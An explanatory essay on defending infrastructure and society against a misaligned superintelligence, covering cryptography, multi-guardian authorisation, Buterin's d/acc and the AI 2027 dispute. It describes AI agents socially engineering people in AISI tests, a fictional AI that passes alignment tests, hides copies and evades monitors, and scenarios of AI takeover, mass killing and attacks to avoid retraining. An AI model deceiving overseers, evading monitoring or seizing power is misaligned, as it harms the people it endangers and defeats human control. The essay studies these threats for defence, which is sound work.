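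Suppose Alice, in the grid's control room, wants to send Bob, at the substation, the message OPEN to tell him to open a breaker. They share a sheet of random letters, and the next four, XMCK, are the key. Alice numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. O (14) plus X (23) makes 37, which wraps round to 11, or L. The whole message becomes LBGX. Bob subtracts the key and reads OPEN.

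AIvan intercepts LBGX. If the key was XMCK, the message was OPEN, but if the key was TUME, the message was SHUT. Each of the 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possible four-letter messages has exactly one key that would turn it into LBGX, and all the keys were equally likely. So the chance of seeing LBGX was the same whatever Alice wanted to say, and by Bayes' rule

P(message | LBGX) = P(message).

The intercepted text carries no information about the message except its length, so thinking harder does not help AIvan. If it gave OPEN a 90 per cent chance before seeing the text, it should give the same chance afterwards. It could try every key in an instant, but it would only get a list of every possible four-letter string, with nothing to mark the right one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949.

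The proof requires a key that AIvan cannot predict, so the key cannot come from an ordinary computer formula. Physical noise is a better source. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until visible motion becomes unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence removes this uncertainty.

Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. This makes the one-time pad impractical between strangers on the internet, but it would suit a substation. A link carrying 100 bytes of commands per second would use about three gigabytes of key a year, so an engineer could carry many years' supply on a memory stick.

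### What the one-time pad leaves exposed

*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* acknowledges that one-time pads failed in practice during the Second World War, despite the proof that they are secure. The proof assumes that each key is used only once, but in the best-known case, a Soviet supplier printed duplicate pages of key in 1942. When two messages use the same key, subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves a mixture of two ordinary texts, which a patient codebreaker can separate. American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 Soviet messages.

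The pad also doesn't stop AIvan from changing a message. If AIvan guesses that LBGX means OPEN, it can add the difference between SHUT and OPEN, letter by letter, and send PTWD instead. Bob subtracts XMCK and reads SHUT. For a power grid this is worse than eavesdropping, since an attacker cares more about controlling the breakers than about reading the instructions. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter described an equally strong remedy, a short tag computed from the message and another random key. A forger can match the tag only by luck, however much computing power it has. Alice and Bob can make a lucky match as unlikely as they like, but neither the pad nor the tag prevents AIvan from cutting the line.

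The message has to appear unencrypted at each end of the line. AIvan might read it from Alice's screen or take over her computer. RAND similarly notes that AI companies' research secrets can leak through conversations and visible screens. The new physics in the story might also help AIvan here, perhaps by making it possible to sense what happens inside a shielded room. Shannon's proof covers only the message's transit between Alice and Bob, so the rest of the system's security depends on equipment and people, including the engineer with the memory stick.

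### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call humans side channels, meaning routes by which an attacker can bypass a protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that every attempt risks detection. AI agents have already begun to make such attempts. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in late July 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes this as socially engineering humans. AISI counted 19 instances in 122 test runs, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, and none of them succeeded. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue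 again*) that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The failures are weak evidence of how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

The proposed defence is multi-party authorisation, under which a device acts only after several people approve. A shared-secret scheme goes further by splitting the key itself, and Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. If any two guardians should be able to recover a secret number, the method uses a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each guardian one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible crossing, so a guardian whom an AI has won over cannot give it any useful information about the secret. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders so that every secret stays equally likely. Curves of higher degree raise the number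 of guardians needed to three, five or more. As with the one-time pad, extra computing power does not help someone who has too few points.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the guardians can fail together. Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of winning over any one guardian, and the five guardians decide independently. The chance that all five give in is 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the AI finds one deception that fools them all, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032, or about 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the shared deception would account for most of the risk under many other values too.

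| Guardians who must all agree | Attack succeeds if guardians are independent | Attack succeeds with a 5% chance of a shared deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00001% |

The second and third guardians reduce the risk a great deal, but further guardians reduce it by almost nothing. An operator with three guardians would do better to work on the 5 per cent than to add a fourth.

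In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Moving the money required several people to sign. The thieves tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so each signer saw a routine transfer while approving a different one. The approvals failed together because all the signers trusted the same page (a common-cause failure), so the thieves did not have to corrupt or persuade them one by one.

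Guardians are therefore more useful if they get their information from different places. One might check the request on a separate device, another might telephone the engineer who supposedly made it, and a third might work for a different organisation. A compulsory one-day wait would give them time to discover that a claimed emergency was false. These rules suit rare, serious actions such as replacing a controller's software, but not automatic equipment that has to disconnect a damaged power line within a fraction of a second. They also work less well for frequent requests, because people who approve dozens a day tend to stop reading them.

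Having several guardians also makes it more likely that someone reports the AI. Suppose each of five guardians has a 20 per cent chance of consenting, and half of those who refuse report the AI. If the AI approaches all five at once, the chance that nobody reports it is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent. A more careful AI would approach them in turn and stop at the first refusal, which lowers the chance of a report to about 50 per cent. If the AI deceives all five, nobody reports it.

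### Broken safeguards and the case for delay

Several of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The control network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, yet the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got in, probably on removable drives, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. A Faraday cage stops working when someone props the door open. Limiting bandwidth does little to protect a password, which is only a few bytes long. The full RAND report nevertheless suggests that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. That is hard to believe of the safeguards in their present state. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes the mistake of picturing an attacker who looks at the defence and gives up, and anyone who expects a superintelligence to stop at an air gap is making that mistake.

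Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that a barrier can be worth having even if it only slows and exposes the attacker. Stuxnet partly supports this. Crossing the air gap took a sophisticated operation with a route into the plant through outside contractors or staff, whereas an attacker can break into an exposed controller with a default password in an afternoon. But the operation went on for many months before anyone recognised it, and delay only helps a defender who is watching and can respond.

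The response also has to come early, so an alarm at the first substation is far more useful than one raised after the AI has copied itself abroad. In another RAND paper, from November 2025, Vermeer studied what people could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Measures severe enough to impede it would also disrupt essential services, and would probably not work fully because the internet has many redundant paths. Specialised AI programs to hunt it down are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

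The hypothesis is left with some narrow guarantees and a plausible case for delay. A superintelligence cannot read a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad or rebuild a key from too few shares. No one yet knows whether engineers can assemble such parts into a grid that resists a superintelligence, because each connection between a cipher, a machine and a person is a new place to attack. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by cryptographers and others, plans to study whether guarantees still hold when engineers combine models, tools, people and institutions.

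Doing that research and applying it will both take time. The RAND report calls for thorough and repeated re-evaluation of security, which could take years for a large system. This presumes a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the change takes weeks, the defenders will face AIvan's final powers with only the protections they installed against its earlier ones. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* supports part of this point, reporting as a common finding of RAND's research that the tools for a crisis must exist long before it begins. Alice and Bob would therefore need to go straight to the one-time pad while AIvan can still only look for stored keys.

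## Defensive acceleration and the dispute over the AI 2027 scenario

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Vitalik Buterin's programme for technology in general, and it also aims to have defences ready before an attacker can defeat the old ones. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance faster and had little patience with people who feared it. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone would not lead technology in the right direction. His position is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the political condition that defences should not give more power to a central authority.

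Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains. Large-scale physical defence protects people and infrastructure against force and disruption. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, give better fortifications and Starlink as examples. Starlink is a satellite internet service that can keep a region connected after an attacker cuts its ground cables. Biological defence includes vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Cyber defence protects computers and data, often with cryptography. Informational defence protects people's judgement against lies and manipulation. One of Buterin's examples is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with each other rate the correction as helpful.

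The sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), imagines these domains working together during an outbreak in 2042. A day after scientists publish the genetic sequence of a new virus, people's pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment are due within weeks. A man with an immune condition has a personal AI that steers him towards restaurants with safe air, using readings from thousands of strangers' devices. Cryptography keeps those readings private, so people are willing to share them. Air filters have already slowed the spread so much that it is enough for 60 per cent of people to wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when infected. The virus, which might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier, is gone two months later.

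### Why Buterin ties defence to decentralisation

Buterin's political argument is that free societies do well where defence is easy. He mentions Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people lived for centuries largely beyond the reach of any state. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by the rule of the strongest. But he explicitly rejects the model of feudal lords in castles, which are excellent defences but leave the lord to decide who may come in.

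Buterin also defends the programme by describing what happens when people keep only part of it. Spreading technology widely without favouring defence may prevent one group from ruling the world, but it leaves the world exposed to catastrophe, or to a protector who takes charge during an emergency and never gives up power. Favouring defence under central control means relying on an authority that may itself be the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization was very slow to describe as airborne. Slowing all technology down would sacrifice large benefits, and he thinks it cannot last, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

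Defence and decentralisation are less closely connected than this suggests. Smallpox, perhaps the greatest success of biological defence, disappeared after a centrally coordinated campaign in which health workers traced cases from village to village. Clean air in every school would probably also need a building code and someone to enforce it. Buterin's argument is stronger for misaligned AI than for disease, because an AI, unlike a virus, might take over a central defence system and use it to attack.

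### The race ending of AI 2027

Buterin first presented d/acc as a programme for technology as a whole. A much harder test of it was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025 as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has solved alignment and continues because it fears losing to China. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, jointly create a successor called Consensus-1, which politicians trust. Consensus-1 covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills most people within hours, using biological weapons that have already spread unnoticed, and its drones kill most of the survivors.

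In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than the scenario does, but he does not dispute its dates here or ask whether a superintelligence would be hostile. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but his argument only requires them to be realistic in a world that also contains Consensus-1.

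### Biological defence

Buterin would make buildings safer with ventilation, filters and UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light inactivates viruses in the air. He would add constant background testing so that people learn within hours that they are infected. Other sensors would screen for unknown viruses, which ordinary PCR tests cannot do because they copy a genetic sequence that must be known in advance. He would also use medicine to strengthen people's immune systems against many diseases at once.

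He estimates that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases 4-fold, immediate quarantine another 3-fold, and even a crude boost to the immune system another 1.5-fold, for a combined cut of 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). This would lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, by the same factor. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For measles, among the most contagious diseases known, the usual estimate is 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold cut would reduce 12 to 0.67, so 100 cases would lead to 67, then 44, then 30, until the outbreak died out. The same cut would reduce 18 only to 1, so each case would lead to one more on average and the outbreak would not shrink.

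Buterin says the measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. This holds for most of the range of estimates of how contagious measles is, but with no margin at the top of the range. He also gives a looser estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and measles would still spread at the lower end of that estimate.

| Cut in transmission | Reproduction number of 12 becomes | Reproduction number of 18 becomes |
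|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7.2-fold (clean air covers half of infections) | 1.67 | 2.5 |

The total depends heavily on coverage, as the last row shows. If the filters and lamps reach only the places where half of all infections happen, half of transmission is unchanged and the other half falls to a quarter of its previous level, leaving 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original. That is a 1.6-fold cut instead of a 4-fold one, and it lowers the total reduction from 18-fold to 7.2-fold. Multiplying the three figures also assumes that each measure works equally well when the others are in place, which nobody has tested at this scale. But Buterin regards his figures as far from the best achievable, and most airborne diseases spread much less easily than measles, so even a 7.2-fold cut would usually be enough for them.

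Buterin therefore has a good case that cleaner air and faster detection could turn many pandemics into small outbreaks. His case is weaker for an engineered disease, which need not resemble any existing one, and he grants that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His measures would not protect against mosquito-sized killer drones, which appear in the scenario from 2029, or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. He replies that neither the drones nor mirror life could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario.

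### Cyber defence

Buterin expects the end state of cybersecurity to favour defence strongly, whereas many security professionals believe that software will always have holes and that the best defenders can do is patch them quickly. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs in the short term. But once everyone has such tools, he argues, developers can run them on each new version of their software before releasing it, so an attacker with the same tool finds only the bugs that remain.

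The first turn is valuable because the developer can run a bug-finding tool several times before an attacker does. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable bugs and each run finds 99 per cent of those that remain. One run leaves about ten, which is enough for an attacker. Three runs leave an average of 0.001, so the program very probably has none left. This works only if the tool misses bugs at random. If the attacker's AI can find a type of bug that the developer's tool always misses, more runs will not help, and the developer needs a better tool or a proof.

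Buterin supports his forecast with a chart of falling bug rates in well-made software, but OpenAI's research tool compiled the data, and a falling rate may never reach zero. The bugs that Claude found while verifying open-source libraries in 2026 are better evidence, although the software was already in use, so its developers had not had the chance to check it this way before release.

He expects some bugs to survive because it is difficult to say what people want, and others to survive in programs whose security matters so little that companies prefer to spend their gains on new features. He argues that neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is clearly true of the low-security programs. It is more doubtful for the first exception, because a stolen password that lets an attacker into the grid is partly a problem of saying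 what people want.

Buterin has another argument for people who find this too optimistic. *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If together they could not write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario claims. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks even a superintelligence could not write secure code. It does not show that the copies would write secure code for us, since in the race ending they are working against humans.

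### Defence against persuasion

Good filters and secure software are useless if an AI convinces people that they don't need them, or that anyone who builds defences is a criminal. Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet, so that no single network shapes what everyone believes, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and is explicitly loyal to the owner. A simple forerunner of such an AI is Message Checker, an app in Taiwan that scans for suspicious links and rumours on the user's own phone. Such tools could sell as protection against scams long before anyone needs them against a superintelligence.

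A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst almost as capable. The analyst could help without being the better persuader, by pointing out that a message contains a false claim or that its sender has told other people the opposite. Checking an argument is often easier than inventing one. Buterin accepts that universal adoption is unlikely on the scenario's timetable. But if everything important happens within a single election cycle, protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions may be enough, and many of them already consult several AIs.

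Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal analyst would be as untrustworthy as the persuader. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some users develop while talking to chatbots. The harm was foreseeable, and this defence would have been far easier to build than protection against a superintelligence. The example gives some reason to doubt that protective AI will appear on time without special effort, though it does not show that the defence is impossible.

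### Three preconditions and the problem of a single leader

Buterin says that his defences, or at least those that protect more than a few hobbyists, depend on three conditions.

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack the defences of every country, city or other security zone at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

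His arguments about software and persuasion are meant to establish the second and third conditions. He treats the first as a political choice. Governments could all come to depend on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to police forces and armies, or they could combine local systems with open-source ones. A hundred independent police forces running the same company's software would nominally meet the first condition, but one successful attack on that software might defeat them all.

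Kokotajlo agrees that careful countermeasures could defeat any particular strategy, including biological weapons, and that a friendly AI and the company behind it could deploy them fast enough. But he does not expect such a rival to exist, because the first superintelligences may be misaligned and may use their lead to prevent competitors from appearing, through political manoeuvres or by selling better products. Those same AIs would then supply the protective devices in Buterin's reply, and could sabotage them. So the main disagreement is about who controls the second-strongest AI, much more than about filters or software.

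Buterin himself had described the danger of a single leader a year earlier. He told Wiblin that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, two AIs could start with capabilities of 1 and 0.9, each growing at a rate equal to the square of its capability, so that doubling the capability makes it grow four times as fast. A capability that starts at c reaches c / (1 − ct) after time t, so the two develop as follows.

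| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

The leader and the follower look evenly matched for most of the period, and then the follower falls far behind. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, and real growth would eventually run into limits on chips and energy. But a defence that relies on the second-strongest AI depends on that AI staying close to the strongest. In the 2025 reply, Buterin says he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, so he opposes the idea that a well-meaning company should race to build the dominant AI. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and wants countries to govern AI development together.

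Several strong AIs might not be much safer than one. AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might share the same flaws, a common-cause failure. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another participant thought that one of them might instead side with humans in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a bargain. Decentralisation therefore helps against misaligned AI only if at least one of the capable systems is trustworthy.

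That is still a lower requirement than the one in *AI 2027*, where everything depends on the leading AI being aligned. In the same exchange, Tom Davidson concluded that if Buterin is right, people should be much happier with a world in which only one company solves alignment, and more reluctant to merge all the companies into a single project. Kokotajlo doubts that the company that solves alignment could keep up, because he expects the extra alignment work to delay it by more than three months.

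### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin thinks humans could deter Consensus-1 without being able to win a war against it, because a high probability that an attack would even partly fail might discourage an AI in a powerful position from trying. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80, and the result of a failed attack, such as being shut down, at 0. An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p on average, which is more than 80 only if p exceeds 0.8. A defence that works one time in four would therefore deter this AI.

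The argument is weaker for an AI with less to lose. If it values its present position at only 20, perhaps because its developers plan to retrain it, it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 0.2. An AI that expects its chances to improve may also wait, in which case the defence has only postponed the attack. The delay could still be valuable if people use the time well.

Deterrence also requires that a partly failed attack harm the AI. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, it runs its own factories, power supply and drones. If a tenth of humanity survived in scattered shelters, the attack would have partly failed, but the survivors might be unable to retaliate. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the precondition about local control of security, because people must still be able to shut down data centres or fight back after the first attack.

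Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be less tidy than in his scenario, and he can imagine a messy war instead of one clean strike. He still expects humanity to lose. He thinks the AI would be more skilled than its opponents and also in a stronger position, because by then both the company that built it and the American government would trust it. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, running to about 2035, that shows step by step how the defences get built and who builds them. He predicted that the middle of that scenario would be hard to write, because nobody could build the loyal analysts before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

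### Protecting the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin would like defence to rely more on protecting potential targets and less on hunting down every attacker. The alternative he has in mind is a dominant power that watches everyone to catch attackers early. The 2025 sequel describes an extreme version, in which every person wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. In a world with several rival powers, none would let another run such a system. A powerful AI that took over the system would also have an ideal weapon. An air filter is much less useful to an intruder, who can usually do nothing worse than switch it off.

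This preference is the one item on Buterin's list that Kokotajlo thought he might disagree with. He too would rather armour the sheep, but he says that people sometimes have no choice. Societies hunt down murderers, for example, because they could not feasibly give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He wants to judge each threat separately, and he thinks armour is not enough against superintelligence. He believes the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, even if some weaker ones are not.

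The comparison with murder shows that hardening cannot be the whole answer to every threat. But the police can hunt murderers because they are far stronger than any single murderer and have most people on their side. Hunting a superintelligence would require another superintelligence that people could trust, which is why Kokotajlo's argument leads to alignment. Without one, hunting fails completely, whereas hardening may still prevent some of the harm. Buterin asks only for a larger share of the effort to go into hardening, and he also calls alignment research and slowing down AI good in themselves. He and Kokotajlo therefore differ more in emphasis than in what they recommend.

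### Buterin's position in 2026

Buterin has kept the main ideas of d/acc as AI has advanced quickly. In May 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande), he discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. By October he was less reassuring about cryptography, one of the foundations of cyber defence. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports his warning that progress in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital money and private messages. Many defences use the same few ciphers, so a single mathematical shortcut like the one that broke SIKE could also break his condition that no attacker can hack them all at once.

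Buterin's fullest recent statement is *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), an essay of 28 November 2026 that is again directed against a co-author of *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander. Alexander had defended "Plan C", under which safety-minded AI companies race ahead of the others, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use their lead to work on alignment. They would release the result just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same thing as the cruder wish to beat the other side to powerful AI. He asks people to act in ways that would still be good if everyone copied them, and argues that Plan C fails that test. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he fears that several companies following the plan would each see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat.

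*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he would rather pause than race. His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees on, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Buterin's objection applies mainly to what the companies would do while still trying to widen their lead.

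Buterin wants defensive AI tools to be so widespread that no organisation has a decisive advantage, rather than relying on one trusted leader. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists publicly available models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders as safeguards. Buterin sympathises with companies, in China and elsewhere, that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Published weights help small countries and local defenders keep up with the leaders, but attackers can download them too. Wide access therefore makes the world safer only where defenders benefit more from the same model than attackers do. That is plausible for checking new software before release and much less certain in biology.

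He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds them all. This would contain the model itself rather than harden the world against it. The proposal seems to conflict with publishing weights, but it presumably belongs to the part of the November essay on what he would do if he were more convinced about superintelligence and more opposed to open models. He claims only medium confidence in any of his views about AI, and thinks anyone more confident about where the world is heading is "totally crazy".

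## Why critics expect some route to stay open

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* offers a defence against each of the AI's weapons. Critics of hardening can accept all these defences and still object, because they expect an attacker to use whatever the defenders have left out. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that someone attacking a computer network chooses the time and method, whereas the defender has to secure the network against every type of attack.

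### Routes and steps

Suppose there are 20 attack routes to a catastrophe, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. Their chance of closing all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one stays open. The chance of closing every route falls quickly as the number of routes grows.

| Chance of closing each route | All of 5 routes | All of 20 routes | All of 100 routes |
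|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real routes are often not independent. Cutting a substation off from the internet, for example, closes every route that runs through its internet connection. If all 20 routes depended on a single measure, the chance of closing them all would be 95 per cent instead of 36, but a failure of that measure would open all 20.

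The attacker has a similar problem within each route, because it must complete every step. The attack on the power grid had five steps, from the stolen password to the locked-out operators. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third.

An attacker with 20 such routes could try them in turn. If failing had no consequences, it would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one. But failed attacks attract attention. The next table therefore includes some chance, after each failure, that the defenders find the attacker and stop it for good.

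| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attacker's campaign | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 33% |

The critics' calculation therefore applies to attacks that can fail without being noticed, such as searching software for flaws. The need to complete every step matters more when the steps are slow and visible and a failure exposes the attacker, as when an AI tries to acquire a factory or recruit human helpers. A takeover attempt would probably include both kinds of work.

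Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, imagine a misaligned logistics AI called LogiCore-7 that passes its developers' alignment tests. It hides copies of itself under the pretence of making the system more reliable, and gets into the control systems of partner warehouses. Each action looks like normal work. But network monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, a separate system detects that LogiCore-7 is using a suspicious amount of computing power, and people isolate its servers in time. These detections were invented for the story, so they aren't evidence that real monitors would do as well. The story does illustrate why a long campaign is riskier for an attacker than a single intrusion.

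Even in computer security, where attackers can usually try again, experts disagree about who has the advantage. Schneier thinks that attack is generally easier than defence on the internet, but that operations by governments are more evenly balanced. He cites Rebecca Slayton's estimate that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, lists nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one.

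### A plan on nobody's list

The figure of 20 routes is only an example, and nobody knows the real number. *Solving the Right Problem*, a literature review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, notes that the field has no consolidated overview of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Defenders cannot estimate their chance of closing a route they have not thought of.

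In the discussion that followed Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Abram Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan people can come up with. If so, rebutting the plans in a published scenario does little good, because people came up with those plans.

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster is in the same situation. He can't say how he will lose, but he can confidently predict that he will, and finding an answer to one line of attack shouldn't change his mind. The prediction is much less safe if the grandmaster starts without a queen and both rooks. Hardening similarly tries to reduce what a skilled attacker has to work with. Demski is right that a list of rebuttals can't prove that people are safe, but it doesn't follow that some unlisted plan would succeed against a well-defended world.

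In chess, though, both players know all the rules, while a superintelligence may discover new ones. In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's proposal, Barten suggests that an AI might turn new science into weapons, as people did with the atomic bomb, or colonise a nearby region of space and steer a large object towards the Earth. Cryptography could not stop either attack. A city's defenders in 1930 would probably not have planned for a uranium bomb, but one containing 64 kilograms of uranium destroyed Hiroshima fifteen years later.

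Some defences work even if nobody knows the attacker's method. Air filters remove unknown germs along with known ones, stored food helps after any supply interruption, and crews who can work the breakers by hand can restore power no matter what disabled the computers. An unforeseen weapon may also take many visible steps to build. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Soviet spies learned of it years before the first test. People are less likely to notice such steps if AIs already run the factories and nobody inspects those factories.

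### The weapons that already exist

Barten is just as worried about familiar dangers. To show how much defenders would have to protect, he supposes that an AI kills 1 per cent of the world's population as a demonstration and frightens the rest into submission. He lists what it might use: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, conventional weapons reachable over the internet, food and water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars. He counts over 7,000 nuclear weapons in seven countries, though the usual estimates are around 12,000 in nine. He doubts that anyone could protect all of this with the layers of human guardians that Vermeer and Heitzenrater have in mind.

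Very few items in his inventory could kill 1 per cent of the world's population on their own. The main ones are nuclear weapons and contagious diseases, so defenders know where to begin. One per cent is about 82 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so hacked cars would have to cause nearly 70 years' worth of road deaths at once. An accident at a nuclear power station would also fall far short. Defenders still could not ignore the other items, because an attacker might combine several of them, and a long breakdown of power and food supplies could kill many more people than the attack that started it.

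Barten himself calls this threat model overly simple. To be frightened into submission, the survivors would have to believe that the AI could strike again and that they could not disable it. Governments have often fought on after enormous losses. But an AI would not need every government to give in, and some might do so after far fewer deaths than Barten supposes.

### Good AGIs against bad ones

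Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons why good AGIs may fail to stop bad ones, although many people expect defenders' own powerful AI to restore the balance. Destruction may be easier than protection. People may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act. The defenders may lack the necessary resources. They may also have to prevent anyone from creating a bad AGI, because responding after one appears may not be enough.

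Suppose a power company's AGI discovers a hostile one running on thousands of hacked computers in other countries. The hostile AGI can hack thousands more, but the company's AGI needs its owners' permission before it touches someone else's machine, and the owners will want legal advice first.

Otto and SammyDMartin argue that the law would restrict a defensive AI more than an attacking one. A defensive AI that obeys its owners must also obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. A security company's AI would therefore have few powers outside its clients' networks. An AI working for the police would have to wait until an attacker broke the law, and it would have to stop at the border. The attacker could steal money, break into servers and pay people to help it. The defender would still have some advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and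 cooperation from the authorities.

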